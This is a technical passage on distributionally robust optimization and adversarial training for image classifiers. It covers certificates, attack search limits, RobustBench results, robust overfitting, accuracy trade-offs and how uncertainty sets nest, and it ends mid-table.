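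They also give a version for a particular test set that has no sampling term:

$$\frac1{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i\;\max_{c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

The left side is the loss under an attack with a separate budget for each test example. With squared distance as the cost, the attack can move each input by at most $\sqrt\rho$. The right side bounds the loss under every such attack, whereas PGD measures the loss only under the attacks it finds. The bound holds only for those test examples, and only if the inner search finds the true maximum.

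### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues first trained small networks on points in a plane, labelled only by their distance from the centre, so the ideal boundary is a circle. ERM and one-step adversarial training produced lopsided boundaries, which left some directions easier to attack. Their method produced a nearly symmetric boundary with ELUs, but the boundary was still uneven with ReLUs.

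On MNIST, they set $\gamma$ to about 0.37 and gave the competing methods a perturbation budget that matched the average perturbation in their own method. All the methods, including ERM, classified at least 99 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Under PGD attacks, every form of adversarial training did better than ERM, and the penalised method did best, whether the attacks were measured by Euclidean distance, as in training, or by the largest change in any pixel. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images. For the rest, gradient ascent may stop below the true maximum, so the computed certificate is not strictly an upper bound.

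Halving the penalty on perturbations strengthened the adversary used in training, but more than 10 per cent of the images then failed the concavity condition, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Compared with networks trained against perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel, the method with this lower penalty did better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks.

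A third experiment tested a different kind of shift. In the cart-pole task, a program learns by trial and error to push a cart left or right so that a pole stays balanced on it. During training, the adversary moved the simulated cart and pole towards less favourable positions, subject to a penalty. After training, the researchers changed the physics, for example by doubling the pole's mass or making gravity five times as strong. The table shows the average number of steps the pole stayed up, out of a maximum of 400.

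| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In three easier environments, both programs completed the full 400 steps. No adversary chose the new physics, so the results suggest that training against small perturbations can also help with some natural shifts. However, the only comparison was with ordinary training, and the task is far simpler than image classification.

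### Where the guarantees stop

The guarantees cover small to moderate perturbations. If the penalty on perturbations is too small to make the inner maximisation strongly concave, the method becomes a heuristic like PGD, and Sinha and colleagues describe certified training against large perturbations as an open problem. Their theory also excludes ReLU networks and the distance that most work on adversarial images uses, the largest change in any pixel. The square of this distance is not strongly convex, so subtracting it from the loss may leave several local maxima. They offer a separate procedure for this distance, but without the same guarantee of convergence.

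Choosing a penalty is also less direct than choosing a perturbation budget. Someone who knows how much a new scanner changes images cannot convert that into a penalty before training, because how far the adversary moves an image depends on how steep the trained model's loss is. The practical approach is to train with several penalties and compare the resulting radii.

### Other losses and adversaries that split examples

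The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it cannot satisfy the smoothness condition. For this loss, Ho-Nguyen and Wright start from a different form of the dual:

$$\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\rho t+\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,1-t\,d_i)\Big\}.$$

A misclassified example counts as 1, and a correctly classified one counts less the farther it is from being misclassified, reaching zero at distance $1/t$. For linear classifiers, this gives a ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat parts, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Because no example can count as more than 1, a badly mislabelled one has limited influence. In tests with mislabelled data, the method was more robust than training with the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. The ramp loss is not convex, but in these tests standard descent methods appeared to find the best solution. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that,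 for one class of symmetric distributions, the problem has only one stationary point.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, keep the penalty on movement but let the adversary split each example into several weighted copies. Each copy moves separately to increase its penalised loss. After each step, an exponential update like the one group DRO applies to groups shifts weight towards copies with a higher penalised loss, while the total weight of each original example stays the same. Using several copies also makes it more likely that one of them reaches a high peak when the penalty is too small to make the penalised loss strongly concave.

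Splitting an example's weight across several perturbed copies cannot raise the worst-case loss of a fixed model, since putting all the weight on the copy with the highest loss does at least as well. Splitting matters when the model and the adversary respond to each other. Suppose a model outputs one number $\theta$, an example sits at 0, the adversary may move it to any $z$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $(\theta-z)^2$. The robust choice is $\theta=0$. An adversary limited to one copy keeps switching ends, moving it to −1 whenever $\theta$ is above zero and to 1 whenever $\theta$ is below. If the adversary instead puts half the weight at each end, the model's expected loss is $\theta^2+1$, which is smallest at $\theta=0$. The adversary cannot do better against $\theta=0$ either, so the even split and the robust model form a saddle point.

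The algorithm also represents the learner as a weighted collection of parameter settings. For a network with one hidden layer, each setting describes one hidden unit. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the process approaches an approximate saddle point if it has very many copies and settings and runs for long enough. These conditions include gradients that change at a limited rate, so the results still depend on smoothness, though they no longer require a large penalty on perturbations.

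## Limits of adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the inputs that its attack finds, and that loss is a lower bound on the worst case.

### A search that can miss the worst input

A network's loss is not concave in its input, so gradient ascent can end at a local maximum and miss the worst perturbation. Suppose that moving one input by $\delta$ gives a loss of $\max(0,\delta)+2\max(0,-\delta)$, and that the perturbation budget is 0.3. Ascent from a small positive $\delta$ ends at $\delta=0.3$, where the loss is 0.3. The worst perturbation is $\delta=-0.3$, where the loss is 0.6.

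An exact search is possible in principle for ReLU networks. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none switches, the network's scores are linear in the input. A program can solve one easy problem for each combination of on and off units and keep the worst answer. But if 100 units can switch within the budget, there may be as many as $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-hard, because a ReLU network can encode any logical satisfiability problem.

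Adversarial training lowers the loss that the attack finds, which a model can achieve either by becoming robust or by making the attack fail. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 2. Multiplying all its output scores by 100 raises the lead to 200 but leaves every prediction unchanged, on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{lead}}$. At a lead of 200 it is about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD never moves. An attack that follows the difference between the scores instead of the loss still finds the errors.

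Many published defences turned out to work in a similar way. RobustBench, a public leaderboard run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. This set of four attacks includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 classify 89 to 94 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but less than 0.3 per cent of images attacked with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Another defence makes the gradients erratic by keeping only the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Its accuracy was 18.5 per cent under AutoAttack and 7.4 per cent after 30 restarts of the gradient-free attack.

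AutoAttack is also a search, so it can miss perturbations that fool a network. One network scored 71.3 per cent against AutoAttack, but 64.2 per cent once the testers added perturbations computed on the simpler network from which it was built. To make such overestimates rarer, Croce and colleagues generally accept onto their leaderboard only models that have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation when they make a prediction. Adversarial training has held up well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8 per cent against the strongest PGD attack in their table and scores 44.0 per cent on the leaderboard.

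Certified methods compute an upper bound on the worst case. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can cause an error. The ranges can be much too wide, because the method ignores how units depend on one another. If two units both output $x$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but for $x$ between −0.3 and 0.3 the method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6.

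Such errors build up over the layers, so developers train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn. The one verified model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a five-layer network published in 2020, has a provable accuracy of 32.2 per cent under attack. AutoAttack reduces the network's measured accuracy to 32.6 per cent, so the bound is almost exact, but the network classifies only 44.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

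Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value and a share $p$ of the copies get that answer, no change to the input smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in Euclidean distance can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, this distance is 0.32. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, which is outside the guarantee.

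### Robust overfitting

Even a perfect search would find only the worst inputs around the training examples. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. Deep networks seldom overfit this way in ordinary training. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean attack budget of 128/255, stopping early reduced the error on attacked images from 31.1 to 28.4 per cent. With early stopping, plain PGD training did as well as the best methods of the time.

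Tian and Mao (2023) report in *On Robust Overfitting* that a network with almost no errors on attacked CIFAR-10 training images can misclassify 44 per cent of attacked test images. A network that fits the unaltered training images equally well misclassifies only about 4 per cent of unaltered test images.

In DRO terms, adversarial training minimises the worst-case risk over a ball around the training sample, but an attacker will perturb new inputs, so robustness to attack depends on the worst-case risk over a ball around the true distribution. If the true distribution lay within an infinity-Wasserstein distance $r$ of the sample, a training budget of $r+\varepsilon$ would cover both the sampling error and an attack of size $\varepsilon$. However, $r$ would have to be at least the distance from any new image to the nearest training image with the same label, which for photographs is far larger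 than an imperceptible change.

The ten examples show why attacks can make sampling error worse. Suppose group B makes up 30 per cent of the population but only 20 per cent of the sample. The model's true average loss is then 0.65, while the sample average is 0.60. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the group losses rise to 0.8 and 1.9, so the true adversarial loss is 1.13 and the sample average is 1.02. The sample now underestimates the true loss by 0.11 instead of 0.05, because the attack widens the gap between the two groups' losses.

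Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023), split the gap between training and test performance into a statistical error and an adversarial error, and propose an uncertainty set that covers both. The adversary may move each input within its budget and then reweight the moved examples within a Kullback-Leibler ball. The set also allows for a small share of the training data being corrupt. The method attacks the examples as in standard adversarial training, then gives more weight to those with higher losses after the attack, which adds little computation.

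If a chi-square ball replaces the Kullback-Leibler one, it needs a radius of 0.0625 around the ten examples to include the population in which group B makes up 30 per cent. The attacked losses have a standard deviation of 0.84, so the combined worst-case risk is 1.02 + 0.25 × 0.84 = 1.23, above the true value of 1.13. As with any divergence ball, the mislabelled example gets the most weight, because its attacked loss of 2.9 is the highest.

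Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, cover the sampling error with a Wasserstein ball of order 1. For a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers every example's score by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. The attacked loss is still convex and no steeper than before, so the norm-penalty formula for Wasserstein balls applies to it. If labels cannot change and both distances use the same norm, the objective is

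$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_i\theta^\top x_i+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)\Big)+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ has almost no effect on an example that the model already classifies by a wide margin, whereas the radius $\rho$ penalises large weights even when the training loss is near zero. Selvi and colleagues also let the adversary change labels, subject to a penalty, which no increase in $\varepsilon$ would allow.

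A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains many implausible ones. Selvi and colleagues therefore add a second ball around an auxiliary dataset, such as synthetic data or data from another source, and restrict the adversary to distributions in both balls. If both balls contain the true distribution, so does their intersection, and the adversary has fewer other distributions to choose from. The exact problem is NP-hard even with one example in each dataset, so they solve a convex approximation, which can leave the auxiliary data unused if it does not help.

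In one of their tests, a classifier distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, using 1,000 training images and 1,000 auxiliary images by other writers. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean budget 128/255 | Pixel budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.55 | 99.93 | 100.00 |
| Adversarial training | 1.55 | 3.36 | 2.60 |
| Adversarial training on both datasets | 1.19 | 2.54 | 2.38 |
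| With one Wasserstein ball | 0.64 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| With two intersecting balls | 0.53 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

The intersection also had the lowest error on all ten of the smaller datasets tested. The approach does not yet extend to deep networks, because the argument requires a convex loss. The approach also needs constraints for every pair of a training example and an auxiliary one, or 2.5 billion pairs for two datasets of 50,000 images each. With ample training data, the second ball stops being useful because its radius cannot fall below the distance between the two sources.

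Sampling error may not fully explain robust overfitting in neural networks. Tian and Mao saved a network at many points during adversarial training. They used each saved network to perturb the training and test images, then trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, without further attacks. On CIFAR-10, the new networks' error on the perturbed test images rose from 3.6 to 23.9 per cent between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, as robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low.

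The attacked images had therefore become harder to learn from, even for a network that had not been adversarially trained before. Tian and Mao link this to the directions of the perturbations, which spread out more as training went on even though the perturbations became smaller, but their evidence is a correlation. They also note that earlier explanations contradict each other, since one attributes the problem to examples with high adversarial loss and another to examples with low adversarial loss. They add that the remedies so far reduce the test error by only a few percentage points.

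### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ordinary ResNet-50 listed by Croce and colleagues scores 76.5 per cent, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 64.0 per cent. Under attack with a budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained network scores 35.0 per cent and the ordinary one scores zero.

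In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no amount of data removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The label is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features each equal a small multiple $\eta$ of the label plus noise of standard deviation 1. With $p=0.95$, the strong feature alone gives 95 per cent accuracy. Averaging 10,000 weak features with $\eta=0.03$ gives 99.9 per cent, because the noise largely cancels.

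An adversary with a budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature from $\eta$ to $-\eta$ times the label. The weak features of an attacked positive example then have exactly the distribution found in ordinary negative examples. Only the strong feature still differs, and each of its values is at most $p/(1-p)$, or 19, times as likely in one case as in the other. A classifier can therefore recognise attacked positive examples at most 19 times as often as it mistakes ordinary negative examples for positive ones. The same holds with the classes swapped, so for an ordinary error rate of $e$,

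$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack.

The construction assumes that a tiny change can reverse the features behind the last few points of accuracy, and it does not establish that this is true of photographs. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a combination of an ordinary and a robust network scores 95.2 per cent on unaltered images and 69.7 per cent under attack, while the leaderboard's ordinary network scores 94.8 and zero. The comparison favours the combination, which is larger and used additional data, and the best ordinary classifiers score close to 100 per cent on unaltered images. Even so, a classifier can now gain much robustness on these images while losing only a few points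 of accuracy.

Some of the limits of adversarial training may come from a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that in a simple problem with $d$ features and normally distributed noise, a single training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but any learning algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, for high robust accuracy.

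Robust classification can need more training examples than ordinary classification because an attack adds up estimation errors that would otherwise cancel. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and there are a million features, each equal to the label or its opposite, plus noise with standard deviation 20. A classifier estimates each feature's direction by averaging the training examples. With one example, it is about 99 per cent accurate on new inputs, because the million errors in its estimated weights have random signs and mostly cancel. An adversary that can change each feature by up to 0.2 pushes every feature against its estimated weight, so all the errors count against the classifier and accuracy falls to zero. Accuracy under attack is about 43 per cent with ten examples and above 99 per cent with twenty. The extra examples are not always necessary, as Schmidt and colleagues show that thresholding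 the pixels first removes the need for them in a model of nearly black-and-white images like those in MNIST.

Results on CIFAR-10 support the view that more data helps. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the best model trained without added images scores 58.1 per cent under attack and 86.1 per cent on unaltered images. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), used 300 million synthetic images and scores 73.7 and 93.7 per cent. It is also a much larger network, so the data do not account for the whole gain. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of image in 100 classes, the top model was also trained on synthetic images. The leaders in spring 2026 were as follows, with accuracies in per cent.

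| Dataset | Pixel budget | Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | about 267 million | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | about 197 million | 78.6 | 59.7 |

All three results come from work first published in 2023 or 2024. To see how far scale alone could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula for the adversarial loss,

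$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images scored 71.6 per cent under attack, against 70.7 for the older one with 267 million.

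The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90 per cent, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times the computation used to set the current record. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but it suggests that further progress will have to come more from better methods than from scale.

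Some of the remaining errors may be due to invalid test images. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or produced a clear picture of something else. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5 per cent and the human estimate to 96.5 per cent. The panel was small, but the finding is consistent with the earlier warning about pixel distance, because a budget of 8/255 is already enough to change what some images show.

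### Other norms, larger changes and natural shifts

A model trained against one kind of perturbation may have little protection against another. The table compares two linear classifiers on a single example. The first uses one feature with a value of 1, and the second averages 100 features, each with a value of 0.2. For each classifier, the table shows how large a perturbation must be to reduce the score to zero.

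| Measure of the perturbation | One strong feature | Average of 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature | 1 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean distance | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of all changes | 1 | 20 |

Training against attacks with a budget of 0.5 on the largest change to any one number would favour the first classifier. A Euclidean attack of length 1.5 defeats that classifier but not the second. Similarly, an attack on a CIFAR-10 image with the leaderboard's standard Euclidean budget of 0.5 can change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times what a pixel budget of 8/255 allows.

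Training against several kinds of attack at once is the direct remedy, but each added attack makes the problem harder for the model. The network's design can also help. Many recent networks begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Singh, Croce and Hein replaced this step with a few ordinary convolutions, which process small overlapping regions, and trained ImageNet classifiers against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. The replacement improved robustness to attacks limited by Euclidean distance and by the sum of all changes, neither of which was used in training.

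Robustness can also end abruptly at the training budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it did, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that. Digits in MNIST are almost entirely black and white, so a network can cancel small changes by rounding each pixel. Rounding fails once a change pushes pixels past the threshold, and the training objective doesn't reward resisting changes larger than the budget.

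Most natural changes to an image are far larger than these budgets, but do much less damage for their size. Blending an image equally with light grey fog of brightness 0.8 changes every black pixel by 0.4, about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network scored 74.4 per cent, and the three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. One explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine-grained patterns and rely on broad differences in brightness, which fog washes out.

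Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across the simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10, which include noise, blur and compression. The ordinary network scores 73.5 per cent on these corruptions and the best network trained against a pixel budget scores 82.8, though the latter is larger and saw extra data. The benefit does not carry over to the ImageNet version, where an adversarially trained network scores 36.1 per cent and a smaller, ordinary one scores 39.5. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image, reaches 49.3 per cent without adversarial training.

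Adversarial training and data augmentation can also work together if the adversary uses a better measure of distance. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, a small network trained with a version of AugMix scores 86.6 per cent. Adding an adversary that is limited in how much it can change a network's internal representation of the image, rather than its pixels, raises the score to 88.5 per cent.

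## How the uncertainty sets contain, exclude and combine with one another

A fixed model has a different worst-case risk under each uncertainty set. The table gives these risks for the ten examples, what each set requires of the user, and the usual way to train with it.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case risk | What the adversary may do | What the user must supply | Usual algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
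| Training distribution only (ERM) | 0.6 | Nothing | Nothing beyond the data | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.25 | 0.97 | Reweight single examples moderately | A radius | Gradient descent on the model and one threshold |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1.8 | Give any example up to 5 times its usual weight | A fraction | Gradient descent on the model and one threshold |
| Group mixtures | 1.0 | Change the groups' proportions freely | A group label for each training example | Exponential updates of group weights, gradient steps for the model |
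| Order-1 Wasserstein ball, radius 0.3 | 1.5 | Move inputs by 0.3 on average | A transport cost and a radius | A norm penalty for linear models, a penalised search for networks |
| Infinity-Wasserstein ball, radius 0.3 | 1.02 | Move every input by up to 0.3 | A norm and a perturbation budget | Adversarial training with PGD |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods because, as with the divergences alone, the radii are not on a common scale. The chi-square radius limits squared changes in weight, the Wasserstein radius limits distances between inputs, and group DRO has no radius. But if one set contains another, their figures can be compared, because the larger set's worst-case risk is at least as high for every model.

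### Which sets contain which

Let $a_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the training data and $p$ the smallest of these shares. A mixture that gives group $g$ the weight $q_g$ multiplies the weight of each of its examples by

$$r_i=\frac{q_g}{a_g}\le\frac1p.$$

The CVaR set at level $p$ consists of all weights that average 1 and lie between 0 and $1/p$, so it contains every mixture of the groups. Weights with this upper limit also satisfy

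$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;\le\;\frac1p\cdot\frac1n\sum_i r_i=\frac1p,$$

and since they average 1, their chi-square divergence is at most $1/p-1$. The CVaR set therefore lies inside the chi-square ball of that radius, and for every model

$$\max_g L_g\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_p\;\le\;\mathcal R_{\chi^2}\quad\text{at radius }\frac1p-1.$$

In the ten examples, $p$ is 0.2, so the radius is 4 and the three values are 1.0, 1.8 and 2.07. By the same reasoning, the mixtures lie in a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\log(1/p)$, here 1.61, whose worst-case risk is 2.32. Hashimoto and colleagues use the radius $(1/p-1)^2$, which is larger than necessary whenever the smallest group's share is below one half.

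A developer who knows only the size of the smallest group can thus bound every group's loss, but the bound is pessimistic because CVaR takes the worst case over all subsets of that size, including those that aren't real groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) describes the CVaR set for $m$ examples and a level of $n/m$ as all mixtures of the uniform distributions on $n$ examples. CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of ten examples is therefore group DRO with all 45 possible pairs as groups. The worst pair consists of the mislabelled example and one from group B, which have nothing in common except a high loss.

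Lowering the bound may not help the worst group. Suppose a change to the model lowers the mislabelled example's loss from 2.6 to 1.6 but raises the losses in group B from 1.0 to 1.2. CVaR falls from 1.8 to 1.4, while the worst group's loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The change therefore improves the CVaR objective but worsens the group DRO objective.

Neither of the sets with risks of 0.97 and 1.0 contains the other. The distribution that puts all its weight on group B is a mixture of the groups, but its chi-square divergence is 4, far outside the ball of radius 0.25. Raising the mislabelled example's weight even slightly relative to the rest of group A gives a distribution that is not a mixture of the groups, but a small enough increase stays inside the ball.

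Of the sets that allow inputs to move, the infinity-Wasserstein ball lies inside the order-2 ball, which lies inside the order-1 ball, when all three have the same radius. The average distance that a plan moves probability is at most the root mean square distance, which is at most the maximum. For example, a plan that moves no probability farther than 0.3 also moves it by at most 0.3 on average. The worst-case risks over the three balls in the ten examples are 1.02, 1.08 and 1.5 respectively. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite a result by Pydi and Jog that gives the corresponding inequality for error rates.

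The gap exists even at a tiny radius. For a finite sample and a small enough $\rho$, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error rate over the order-1 ball is

$$\text{ordinary error rate}+\frac{\rho}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest distance from a correctly classified example to an error. In the ten examples, $\eta$ is about 0.49 and the ordinary error rate is 30 per cent. At a radius of 0.04, the order-1 adversary raises the error rate to about 38 per cent by moving about four fifths of one example's probability all the way across the boundary. With a perturbation budget of 0.04 for every input, the rate would stay at 30 per cent.

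### Which shifts each set leaves out

A chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball cannot contain a distribution with a perturbed input that does not occur in the training data. Suppose the adversary moves one of the ten examples to a new point, so that the point has probability 0.1 under $Q$. If the training distribution gave it a small probability $e$, its contribution to the chi-square divergence would be

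$$e\Big(\frac{0.1}{e}-1\Big)^2\approx\frac{0.01}{e},$$

which grows without limit as $e$ approaches zero. The distance of the move makes no difference, so changing one pixel by 0.001 puts the distribution outside a ball of any radius. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, note that such sets cannot describe adversarial attacks for this reason.

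Transport balls exclude a different kind of shift. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, study the common case in which changing an example's label or its sensitive attribute, such as gender, has infinite cost. Any transport plan with finite cost must then keep all the probability in the cell it started from, where a cell is one combination of label and attribute. Each cell keeps its share, and the plan splits into a separate plan for each cell. For a Wasserstein ball of order $q$ and radius $\rho$, this leaves the distributions that satisfy

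$$\sum_g a_g\,W_q(Q_g,P_g)^q\;\le\;\rho^q,$$

where $P_g$ and $Q_g$ are the distributions of inputs in cell $g$ before and after the shift. A mixture with different proportions lies outside the ball, however large the radius.

The formula also shows how the budget is divided among the cells. With order 1 and a radius of 0.3, a cell with a share of 0.2 can shift by an average of 1.5 if the other cells do not move, and a cell with a share of 0.01 can shift by an average of 30. A small cell can therefore shift more than a large one, which may be reasonable when its few examples describe it poorly. With order infinity, every cell has the same limit of 0.3.

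When the transport cost is infinite only for label changes, a transport ball can include some changes in group proportions. In Waterbirds, the adversary could turn waterbirds on water into waterbirds on land by replacing their backgrounds, which keeps the share of each label fixed. Replacing a background requires a far larger pixel change than the usual perturbation budgets allow. The adversary could not turn waterbirds into landbirds at any radius, because that would change their label.

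Allowing label changes at a finite transport cost removes the exclusion but makes the bound nearly useless. Suppose changing a label adds no transport cost and every example in group A lies 10 units from every example in group B. Moving all of group A's probability to group B then has a transport cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so an order-1 ball of radius 8 contains every mixture of the two groups. The same ball also lets the adversary move both examples in group B by 40 units, which raises the worst-case risk to 0.6 + 8 × 3 = 24.6, compared with 1.0 for group DRO.

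A divergence ball and an infinity-Wasserstein ball have only the training distribution in common if the training inputs lie farther apart than the perturbation budget. Every distribution in the divergence ball keeps its probability on the training inputs, and no probability moves farther than the budget in the infinity-Wasserstein ball, so a distribution in both cannot shift probability from one training input to another. In that case, a guarantee against reweighting gives no guarantee against perturbations, or vice versa.

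### Adversarial training and spurious features

The exclusions imply only that one kind of robustness does not guarantee the other. But *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) presents evidence that adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious correlations.

Their theory concerns linear regression. The worst attack with budget $\varepsilon$ changes the squared error on one example to

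$$\big(|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2,$$

so the model gains from making the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ small. Take one core feature that determines the target and a spurious feature that copies it in training. A model may put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, and both predict the training data equally well. If the copy were three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it alone would do the same. The table gives the dual norm in each case.

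| Limit on the attack | Core feature only | Core feature and copy | Enlarged copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Euclidean distance | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Largest change in any feature | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under the first two limits, spreading the weight over both features forces the attacker to divide its budget. Under the third, the attacker can change both features fully, so an ordinary copy doesn't help, but an enlarged copy is harder to reverse. Moayeri and colleagues found these patterns in simulations with two core and three spurious features. If the copy later takes the opposite sign, the core-only model still predicts correctly, while the second model predicts zero and the third gets the sign wrong.

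They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten with Euclidean budgets and ten with pixel budgets. In one test, they gave each object a new background, taken either from another image of the same class or at random. Nine of the ten Euclidean models lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten pixel-budget models did. For the ResNet-50 with the largest Euclidean budget, the relative loss was 18.9 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the ordinary version.

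In one experiment on Waterbirds, each network's features were kept and a new last layer was trained on the usual skewed training set. The gap in accuracy between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten adversarially trained Euclidean models and for six of the ten pixel-budget models. Adversarial training does not discourage a network from using the background here, because a small pixel budget cannot turn a lake into a forest, and so the link between bird and background holds in every distribution in the ball.

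Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could explain some of their failures on new data. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on two other image sets by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The ratio was about the same for all the networks on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. This supports their explanation that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds, although ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, which may account for part of the difference.

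The evidence is consistent for Euclidean attacks but mixed for attacks with pixel budgets, which most work on adversarial images uses. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of a bird and its background, but not of many other features.

A spurious feature can even improve robustness to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class, and trained networks with different strengths of this correlation. When the test images kept the same correlation, accuracy under attack rose with its strength. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unattacked images. Removing a model's reliance on such a feature could therefore lower its adversarial accuracy while making it more reliable where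 the correlation fails.

### Uneven robustness across classes

Adversarial training also benefits some classes more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. Every class has the same number of images, so the differences do not come from rare classes. The figures are error rates in per cent, and the attack can change each pixel by at most 8/255.

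| Class | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
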